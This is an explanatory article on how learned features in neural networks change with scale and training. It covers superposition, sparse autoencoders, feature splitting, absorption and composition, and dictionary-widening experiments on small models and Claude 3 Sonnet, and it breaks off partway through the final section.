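# Feature splitting, refinement and universality: what happens to learned features as models grow and train further

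## Features, dictionaries and the ways a network's features could change

Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't specify the internal steps by which it turns an input into an output. The network learns those steps from data, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they are. Much of their work describes a network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Arabic script or containing program code, that the network represents and can use.

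Developers keep training their networks and replacing them with larger ones. A larger or further-trained network might learn new features, finer versions of the old ones, or a different set altogether. Two networks of the same size might also learn different features if they start from different random weights. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features.

Whether features persist from one model to the next matters to anyone who wants to reuse a finding. Suppose a team finds the feature that represents security holes in code and builds a monitor on it. The monitor will help with the next model only if that model still has the feature in a form the team can find. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic of a very small language model, discusses universality partly because it affects whether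 lessons from one model carry over to others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models scale. It would widen faster if researchers had to catalogue each model's features from scratch.

Findings can fail to carry over even within one model, and moving to a different network adds another way to fail. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points to cases where a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's internal state) is accurate, but pushing the state along the probe's direction does not reliably change the network's behaviour.

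### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A list of *n* activations is a point in *n*-dimensional space. In some layers each activation is the output of a single neuron, but individual neurons often do not correspond to single features. For example, one neuron in the model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

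Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in activation space instead. If feature *i* has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the activation is roughly

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. In this view, a neuron that responds to a single property is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along one axis.

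A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold can grow exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others.

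*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, readouts along the three directions give 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting the negative values to zero, as the common ReLU function does, recovers the feature exactly. If two features are present, both at strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so ReLU leaves the correct two features at half strength. If all three are equally present, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features as long as the features seldom occur together.

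Many properties of text are rare enough for this to help. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. Shi and colleagues also calculate the gain for two independent features that have only one dimension between them. If each is present with probability *p*, giving the dimension to one feature and treating the other as always absent produces an expected squared error of *p*. Storing the two in opposite directions produces an error of 2*p*², because errors arise only when both are present. At *p* = 0.01, the expected error from sharing is one-fiftieth as large.

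Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

These results suggest two ways features could change as networks grow. A larger layer has more dimensions, so it could represent features that a small network dropped. But Elhage and colleagues also propose that a network in superposition noisily simulates a much larger one that represents the same features without interference. If so, a larger network would mostly represent the same features with less interference. Experiments on toy networks cannot settle which is right, and Elhage and colleagues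 say it is very unclear how much of their findings generalises to real networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also discusses the difficulty of defining a feature. Counting any function of the input as a feature lets in arbitrary mixtures, such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand excludes those that a network may have found before people did. The paper's working definition, which it acknowledges is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is unsuitable for studying how features change with scale because, under it, features survive growth by definition. Defining a feature as a property that the network represents and can use leaves open whether features survive as the network grows.

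### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody knows the feature directions beforehand, so researchers have to estimate them. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder and a decoder do the work:

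$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation, a vector of *n* numbers from one place in the model. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$, adds a vector of offsets $b^{\text{enc}}$, and applies a function σ, such as ReLU, that leaves no negative values. The result *f(x)* is a vector of *m* numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the value of one latent, which is active on an input when its value is above zero. The decoder matrix $W^{\text{dec}}$ has *m* columns, one direction for each latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, then adds the results and a fixed offset $b^{\text{dec}}$. The sum $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. The set of directions is the dictionary, and *m* is its width.

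Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, *S* is a penalty that grows as *f(x)* becomes less sparse, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Bricken and colleagues use the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Without the penalty, a sufficiently wide dictionary could simply copy its input, which would explain nothing. (Some designs do without a penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents on each input.)

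Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the number of active latents per input, averaged over many inputs. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same penalty setting. As the width grew 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304, L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9, while squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

### Latents and features

Latents are part of the SAE. Researchers hope that they correspond to features of the network under study, but the training loss does not guarantee this. Joshi and colleagues say more narrowly that an SAE supplies a sparse set of directions with low reconstruction error, and that another set might work equally well.

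The number of latents does not measure the number of features either, because the researcher chooses it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer of the same model. Shi and colleagues cite a similar warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, that having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

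An SAE can find latents even in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of their model's weight matrices, which destroys any structure learned in training, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Some of its latents still responded to single tokens, and others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code. These latents came from regularities in the text that the scrambled network had preserved. A latent that is active on a recognisable kind of text is therefore only a candidate for a feature and needs further evidence.

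Interventions provide further evidence. One latent in the unscrambled model responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 81% of the tokens on which it is active. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, with no information about how the rest of the model used them, so this effect must come from the model. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can read this property" to a full account of the computation. Showing that a network both represents a property and can use it takes at least a readout and an intervention, and many published latents have been tested only with a readout.

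Papers use the word "feature" in ways that obscure this difference. *Towards Monosemanticity* calls the SAE's own units features, and Joshi and colleagues use the word for any subspace of a representation, meaningful or not. When a paper reports that a wider dictionary "finds more features", it usually means that the dictionary has more latents.

### Four possible changes

Imagine a network that represents program code, and compare it with a later one. Four things could have happened.

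| Change | Example | Observable sign | Consequence for an old detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The later network also represents musical notation | Readouts and interventions for notation work in the later network and fail in the earlier one | It still detects code, and nothing detects notation |
| Refinement | Code divides into Python and C | Narrower units share out the old unit's cases and have different effects on the output | It misses cases if it follows only one of the narrower units |
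| Merging | Separate features for Python and C become one for code | One unit is active on all the old cases, and the network no longer tells them apart | A detector for Python now responds to C as well |
| Replacement | The code feature has no counterpart | No unit matches the old one; a newly trained readout fails if the property is gone and succeeds if its form has changed | It fails, and a rebuilt one works only if the property is still there |

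Showing that a feature was added or replaced is hard, because it requires proving that a feature is absent from one of the networks. In the case of two features stored in one dimension, the best linear probe explains half of a feature's variance however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. A researcher who tried only the linear probe could conclude that the network barely represents a feature that it stores almost perfectly. An SAE can also miss a feature that the network has, since a narrow dictionary may have too few latents to include it.

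Replacement can mean that a network represents the same property differently, or that it no longer represents that property. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries it, from its content, what it is about, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. If the vehicle changes but the content stays the same, a property that once had its own direction might now be spread over several directions or lie along a curve. Shi and colleagues describe work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional plane of GPT-2 Small's activations. A team whose old detector fails on a new model should therefore train a new detector before concluding that the property has gone.

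Refinement is easy to mistake for replacement. After "code" has split into "Python" and "C", there may be no single unit for code, so a search for the old unit would fail. The network can still represent code through the two narrower units together. It may also keep the general feature alongside the new ones.

Leask and colleagues devised a test for whether a latent in a wide dictionary adds information to a narrower one or refines what is already there. They insert the latent into the narrow dictionary and measure the change in reconstruction. If reconstruction improves, the latent carries something the narrow dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates existing information and should replace the corresponding old latents rather than be added to them. Both dictionaries describe the same model, however, so any addition the test detects is to the dictionary, not to the model.

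### Four comparisons

The literature draws on four kinds of comparison, and it is easy to quote the result of one as if it came from another.

Widening the dictionary on a fixed model changes only the SAE, so none of the four changes can have occurred in the network. The result is feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in the wide dictionary replace one latent in the narrow one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for instance, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three. If the more specific latents have different effects on the output, the network does make the distinction, but the experiment cannot show when the distinction arose or whether a smaller network would lack it. Splitting also does not always reflect a distinction in the network. Shi and colleagues report a constructed case in which a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than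 the best dictionary of two, although the data contain exactly two features. Narrow dictionaries, by contrast, blend correlated features into one latent, which can be mistaken for merging in the network.

Comparing one network at different stages of training comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "change". The later weights develop from the earlier ones and the activation space keeps the same dimensions, so researchers can follow a feature from one saved copy (a checkpoint) to the next. They can observe all four changes in the order they happen. However, a feature's direction may drift while its content stays the same. An SAE fitted to an early checkpoint would then make the feature seem to have disappeared when only its direction had changed. This is one reason to use crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on several checkpoints. A single training run also cannot show whether features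 would change the same way in another run.

Comparisons of small and large models address the question that matters most for reuse, but they are the hardest to interpret. All four changes are possible here too, but only in a loose sense, because the small network did not grow into the large one. Each started from its own random weights. Their activation spaces usually differ in dimension, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other has no meaning. Researchers instead match units by activation correlation, running both networks on the same text and looking for units that are active on the same tokens. A general neuron in the small network may then appear to correspond to several specific ones in the large network, a pattern known as neuron splitting. With SAEs, any choice of dictionary width also affects the comparison. A dictionary of equal width may crowd the larger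 network's features together, and a wider one may split latents for reasons unrelated to the network.

Comparing models of the same size and design, trained independently on the same data from different random starts, tests universality by showing which features recur. It cannot show whether growth adds, refines or merges features, because neither model is an earlier version of the other. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models in this way and found that even here, features may match poorly either because the models learned different features or because the two dictionaries split the same features differently. Training a second SAE on the same model from a new random start helps to separate these explanations, since any mismatch between those dictionaries must come from the SAEs.

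A comparison of small and large models also needs a baseline from same-size pairs of networks. If a fifth of the latents in two equal-sized networks don't match, then finding the same mismatch between a small network and a large one is no evidence that size made a difference.

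## Theory: why a wider dictionary splits features

Feature splitting sometimes shows a network's features in finer detail, but it can also come from the SAE's training loss. When two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the one with the lower sparsity penalty has the lower loss. This is often the dictionary with more specific latents, even if the network represents the general property with a single direction.

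### A parent property and a child property

Suppose that 10% of inputs have a parent property, such as "dog", and that 20% of those also have a child property, such as "labrador", which never occurs without the parent. Suppose also that the network represents the parent and child with perpendicular unit vectors $d_P$ and $d_C$, and that each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The network then produces only three activations: zero on 90% of inputs, $d_P$ on 8%, and $d_P + d_C$ on 2%.

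One possible dictionary gives each feature its own latent. Another has one latent for "parent without child", with direction $d_P$, and one for "parent with child", which points along $d_P + d_C$. Many SAE designs fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents' values. The direction for "parent with child" is therefore $(d_P + d_C)/\sqrt{2}$, and its latent needs a value of √2, about 1.41, to reproduce the activation.

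| Input | Share of inputs | Values of "parent" and "child" | Values of "parent without child" and "parent with child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 90% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Parent only | 8% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Parent and child | 2% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Mean L1 | | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Mean L0 | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the second dictionary with either L1 or L0.

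The second dictionary is an example of absorption. One of its latents looks like a parent latent because it activates only on parent inputs, but it does not activate on 20% of them. A team that used it as a detector would miss those inputs. It would also be wrong to infer from these misses that the network does not represent labradors as dogs, because a readout along $d_P$ still gives 1 on every parent input.

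Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, after finding that a latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", where a latent for "short" itself was active instead. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar a year earlier. Their Arabic-script latent was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

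A standard encoder can produce this pattern with a small adjustment, which Chanin and colleagues describe with a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's encoder reads along $d_P - \delta d_C$, so its value falls to 1 − δ when the child is present. The child latent's direction tilts to $d_C + \delta d_P$ and supplies the missing part. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. With directions of length 1, the two latents' values on a parent-and-child input add up to

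$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This sum falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. (Chanin and colleagues' own proof lets the tilted direction grow longer than 1. That makes the mean L1 after full absorption 0.100 instead of 0.108, but the conclusion is the same.)

They also trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four. When they changed only the second feature, so that it occurred only together with the first, the SAE absorbed the first feature into the second one's latent. The other two latents were unaffected. The dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, so having the right width did not prevent absorption.

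Absorption can also occur without a perfect hierarchy. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the SAE still learned a weaker version of the same pattern. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent still fired weakly in some cases where both features occurred. With both features at strength 1, for instance, its value was 0.22 instead of 1.

Absorption and ordinary splitting have the same cause. A dictionary with only one latent would do best with a direction close to $d_P$, active on all parent inputs. Adding a second latent lets the dictionary divide those inputs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the other narrow categories". There is no such leftover category if the children cover all of the parent's cases. For example, Chanin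 and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. That split does little harm, because anyone who finds both latents can combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because the leftover latent still looks like a latent for the whole category.

### Colours and shapes

A wide dictionary can also combine unrelated properties. Suppose every input shows one of three colours and one of three shapes, with all nine combinations equally common. The network represents each colour and each shape with its own unit vector, and all six vectors are perpendicular to each other. For simplicity, this example omits the decoder's fixed offset.

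Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can reconstruct every input with two latents active at a time, so the L0 and L1 are both 2. Nine latents, one for each combination, can also reconstruct every input, but with only one active at a time, at a value of √2. The L0 falls to 1 and the L1 to 1.41. Learning combinations of features in this way is called composition. The nine-latent dictionary has a latent for "blue square" but none for "blue", although the network has a direction for blue and no separate direction for blue squares. As Dorrell recounts, Demian Till argued in 2024 that an SAE with enough latents should be expected to encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

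Adding just one of the nine combined latents, "blue square", to the original six still lowers the mean L0 from 2 to 1.89 and the mean L1 from 2 to 1.93. The "blue" and "square" latents then stop firing on blue squares, so they develop the same kind of gaps as an absorbed parent. The number of latents required limits composition. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if the dictionary keeps them apart and 100 if it combines them, and a third property with ten values would raise these figures to 30 and 1,000. Widening the dictionary removes this limit and may produce new, specific latents that correspond to no new feature of the network.

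### When a split shortens the description

Fewer active latents do not always make a simpler explanation, because a reader also has to be told which latents out of a large dictionary are active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count this cost. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and they propose choosing the SAE that needs the fewest bits to reach a given accuracy. This applies the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most roughly

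$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For a typical SAE on GPT-2 Small, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits, but the comparison favors the SAE because it captures only 93% of the activations' variance. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives a figure of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but the formula above gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the typical SAE's, even though only one latent is active at a time.

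Ayonrinde and colleagues use the same idea to decide when a split is worth having. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on with probability *p*, the average number of bits needed to report its state is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have a latent for each, or it can split them into "A only", "B only" and "both". The split always lowers L0, because one latent replaces two whenever A and B occur together, but it saves bits only if they occur together often enough. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs, and the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they coincide on 5% of inputs, it shrinks from 0.938 to 0.859 bits.

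They tried the principle on images of handwritten digits, training SAEs of different widths to the same accuracy. The widest and sparsest SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the narrow ones had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which different digits could share. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and they judged by eye which latents looked meaningful.

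In the parent–child case, description length also favors a third code over both separate latents and the absorbed pair. Separate parent and child latents take 0.610 bits and the absorbed pair takes 0.544, while the third code takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.2), or 0.541 bits. It first encodes whether the parent is present, and encodes whether the child is present only if the parent is. Ayonrinde and colleagues find that such a code is always shorter than the absorbed pair. The difference here is tiny, but the code keeps a parent latent that is active whenever the parent is present. Ordinary SAE training doesn't favor this code, because two latents would be active when both parent and child are present. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest SAEs whose latents form trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is.

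For the colours and shapes, adding up the entropies favours combined latents such as "blue square", even though colour and shape are independent. The six separate latents need 5.51 bits, while the nine combined latents need 4.53. This happens because the measure counts each latent separately and ignores the fact that an input has only one colour. A code that treated colour as one three-way choice and shape as another would need log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the same as a single nine-way choice. Counting bits can therefore discourage needless splitting only if the code reflects how the properties are related, which researchers seldom know beforehand.

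### Which dictionaries are stable

Dorrell asks a more general question: which dictionaries could minimise the usual loss at all? At a minimum, no small change to the dictionary lowers the loss. From this he derives a condition that every latent *d* must meet:

$$-\big(\cos\theta_{d1},\dots,\cos\theta_{dm}\big)\;\in\;\text{Convex hull}\left\{\frac{\bar z^{(i)}}{\left|\min_j \bar z^{(j)}\right|}\;:\;z_d^{(i)}=0\right\}$$

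On the left, $\theta_{dk}$ is the angle between the directions of latents *d* and *k*. On the right, $z^{(i)}$ lists the values of all *m* latents on input *i*, and the bar means each latent's average has been subtracted. The division rescales each latent's values separately so that the lowest is −1. The set includes only inputs on which latent *d* is off, and its convex hull consists of all weighted averages of its points.

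In words, on the inputs where a latent is off, the other latents must vary enough for some weighted average of their rescaled values to equal minus the cosines between their directions and its own. The more closely two latents' directions align, the closer this target is to −1, so the two must sometimes be off at the same time.

Separate parent and child latents fail this test. Whenever the parent latent is off, the child latent is off too, so its rescaled value is always −1 and the hull is that single point. The condition then holds only if the cosine between the two directions is 1, but they are perpendicular, so it is 0. The absorbed pair passes. The cosine between its directions is 0.71, so the target is −0.71. When the "parent without child" latent is off, the other latent's rescaled value ranges from −1 to 49, and in the reverse case the range is −1 to 11.5, so both ranges contain the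 target.

Independent features easily meet the condition, because turning one off leaves the others free to vary. Strongly correlated features can meet it too, as long as each sometimes takes its full range of values while the other is off. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When Chanin and colleagues let the child occur alone 5% of the time, separate latents for the pair would have met the condition, yet their SAE still absorbed part of the parent.

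Dorrell also checked a real SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Among the 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used in training. He did find some when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent had previously been active only rarely, on French loan words. On French text it was active very widely, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active, so the two had become parent and child. A reused dictionary can therefore stop being a good decomposition of the same network when only the text changes. The absence of parent–child pairs from SAEs is also no evidence about whether networks represent hierarchies, because the usual loss rules out such pairs in either case.

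The condition assumes a dictionary of fixed width. A simpler argument applies if the width is unlimited. Suppose that two latents with different directions are active on the same input. A single new latent in the direction of their sum could reconstruct the input equally well with a lower L1, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Repeating this replacement leads to a dictionary in which only one latent is active on any input. Inputs can share a latent only if their activations lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset. When the penalty is close to zero, the narrowest dictionary with the lowest loss has one latent for each ray in the data.

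The parent–child example has two rays, so splitting ends with the absorbed pair, while the example with colours and shapes has nine rays. Both numbers are small only because every feature had a fixed strength. If the parent's and the child's strengths varied independently, each ratio between them would give a different ray, and this ideal dictionary could keep splitting indefinitely. A stronger penalty stops splitting earlier, because an extra latent can then lower the loss only if some input's reconstruction error is longer than λ.

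### Features that vary continuously

Some features are continuous. A network might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, for example, so that no small set of directions corresponds to separate times. Researchers call such a multi-dimensional feature a feature manifold. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with different numbers of latents, including 4, 8 and 24, on points from a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and wider SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs. The loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of latents, although the data contained only one feature.

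Besides cluttering the dictionary, this could use latents on a common manifold that would otherwise be available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model training as a division of *N* latents among features. They assume that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with *n* latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. Frequencies drop off quickly when α is large, and a small β lets a feature keep benefiting a little from each extra latent even after it has many.

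If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

so the share of latents that find something new shrinks towards zero. In one simulation with a single manifold, the most common feature, and only discrete features otherwise, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, whose values nobody knows. Michaud and colleagues estimate that α might be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents are active in Gemma Scope. That estimate assumes one latent per feature, and absorption, composition and manifolds would each violate this assumption. The researchers measured a β of about 0.05 for SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 1,000 times wider would find only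 about 126 times as many features.

Their own best evidence is against endless splitting. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well, as it would if a feature varied in strength, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents at about two per dimension. Dorrell's argument about rays would still predict endless splitting, because changing a point's distance from the centre does not move it to another ray. The encoder may explain the difference. Dorrell's ideal dictionary can assign latents to inputs in any way, but a ReLU latent is active on everything beyond a straight boundary. Such a boundary can cut a short arc from one circle, but not the same narrow range of angles at every distance from the centre. If real features vary in strength, manifolds may therefore cause much less splitting than the theory of ideal dictionaries suggests. In Gemma Scope, Michaud and colleagues found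 few latents with a near-duplicate neighbour, as they would expect if SAEs were not packing latents onto manifolds.

### An idealized set of features

All of these arguments explain splitting without assuming that the network has finer features for the wider dictionary to find. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues more optimistically conjectured that an idealized set of features exists, and that a narrow dictionary summarizes it by using one latent for a group of similar features. On this account, splitting brings the dictionary closer to that set, because a wider dictionary has room to represent the members of a group separately. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. But they suggested that their one-layer model probably has fewer "true features" than larger models, so even a small dictionary might cover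 them all.

The conjecture and the theory are compatible in some cases. For example, a network may well have separate features for Python and C that a narrow dictionary merges. But if the idealized set means whatever an unlimited dictionary would find, then by Dorrell's result the set depends on the text and the loss as well as on the network. In the example of colours and shapes, that set would contain the nine combinations and none of the network's six features.

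One way to distinguish the accounts is to keep the network fixed and change how often properties occur together in the SAE's training text. The specific latents should mostly reappear if they match features of the network, but if they come from the loss, they should change with the co-occurrences, as they did in Chanin and colleagues' synthetic data. Changing the loss provides a similar test. If a general latent returns under a tree-structured design, the network already had that feature and the earlier SAE missed it.

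The latents' directions can also help show whether "blue square" is a feature in its own right or only a combination. If it is only a combination, its direction should contain nothing beyond blue and square, whereas a separate feature could have a component that neither explains. Meta-SAEs, which break latents' directions down into simpler parts, allow a related test on real dictionaries. It can also help to check whether a second SAE, trained on the same network from a different random initialization, finds the same splits.

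Perhaps the most obvious test is to keep widening the dictionary and see whether the number of features levels off. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues did this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (December 2025), using a network whose task limits the number of meaningful features. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three parity tasks, each of which was to tell whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. They trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer, and with L1 penalties from 0.01 to 10. With a penalty of at least 0.1, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary widened, though a penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept rising over the whole range of dictionary sizes.

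They conclude that an SAE finds structure belonging to the network when sparsity pressure is adequate, but can subdivide features arbitrarily when it is weak. Sparsity pressure causes splitting in the parent–child example, but a stronger penalty also makes the SAE leave small reconstruction errors uncorrected, so adding latents stops helping sooner. The experiment is only weak evidence for the idealized set, because the point at which splitting stops can depend on the penalty as well as on the network. A plateau would also occur at nine latents for the colours and shapes, where the right answer is six.

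Bereska and colleagues' way of counting features also makes a plateau easier to reach. Instead of counting latents, they compute each latent's share of the total activation and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares (using natural logarithms). Four equally active latents count as 4 features, and splitting one of them into equal halves raises the count to 4.76. Splitting a latent with only 1% of the activation raises the count by just 0.7%, so many splits among rarely active latents could go unnoticed. Their SAEs also use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. This rules out the form of absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, which requires the parent latent's encoder to differ from its decoder direction. Bereska and colleagues warn that absolute counts vary with the SAE's design and recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

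## Experiments that widen the dictionary on one fixed model

The theory explains why a wider dictionary might split latents regardless of what the network represents. Experiments on real models can show whether this splitting occurs and whether the extra latents also capture features that the narrower dictionary missed.

### Base64 and mathematics in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, all for the same one-layer model. The narrowest had one latent for base64 text, the next had three, and the widest had many more. Together, the three latents seemed to cover the same text as the single latent in the narrowest dictionary.

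Two of the three were easy to tell apart because one activated more on letters and the other on digits. They mostly promoted the same next tokens, but the digit latent promoted further digits much less. The researchers think this is because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would join two neighbouring digits into one token. After a single-digit token, the model can therefore predict something other than a digit.

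The third latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was its response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The researchers then decoded the examples on which each latent was most active. Only the third latent's examples decoded to ordinary readable characters (ASCII text). Nobody was looking for this distinction, which makes it one of the better cases of researchers learning something about a network from a wide dictionary.

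Splitting also helped to explain some strange latents in the 512-latent dictionary, each of which was active on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. A layer has little reason to represent the token alone, because the model can learn what usually follows a token without using the layer. In wider dictionaries, the researchers found many latents for "P", each active in different contexts and with different effects on the output. The single "P" latent in the smaller dictionary had probably combined cases that the network distinguished.

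In the mathematics example, the narrowest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical writing, and Bricken and colleagues traced them through the wider dictionaries by comparing activations. An ordinary cosine similarity would miss many related latents, because a specific latent is inactive on most of the general latent's tokens. If it is active on a tenth of them, at the same strength, the similarity is only 0.32. The researchers therefore calculated the similarity twice, once on the tokens where the first latent was active and once on the tokens where the second was, and kept the higher value, which would be 1 in this example. They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4.

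One latent could split into several in the next dictionary, but several could also merge into one, so the links did not form a tree. The researchers chose the 0.4 cutoff partly to keep the diagram readable, so the diagram does not measure how common merging is.

Composition would produce this kind of merging. Narrow dictionaries often had latents for one token in any context, or for one context regardless of the token. Wider ones had latents for a particular token in a particular context, and one dictionary had over a hundred that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Tokens and contexts may play the same role here as the colours and shapes in the earlier example.

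The finer latents also favoured different next tokens. A general latent for "the" in mathematical prose favoured words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the widest dictionary, a version for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology favoured "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory favoured "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". As with the Arabic-script latent, these effects must come from the model, not the SAE.

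However, this doesn't establish that the model has a separate feature for "the" in machine learning. Suppose it has one direction that favours nouns after "the" and another that favours machine-learning vocabulary. A latent pointing along their sum would favour "dataset" and "classifier" too. The predictions show that the model distinguishes the contexts, but not whether it uses one feature for each combination or combines separate features.

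### Rarer concepts in a large model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens.

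| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Alive latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The San Francisco latents are an example of splitting. But the two wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the narrowest one, where the latents with the nearest directions did not seem to be about earthquakes.

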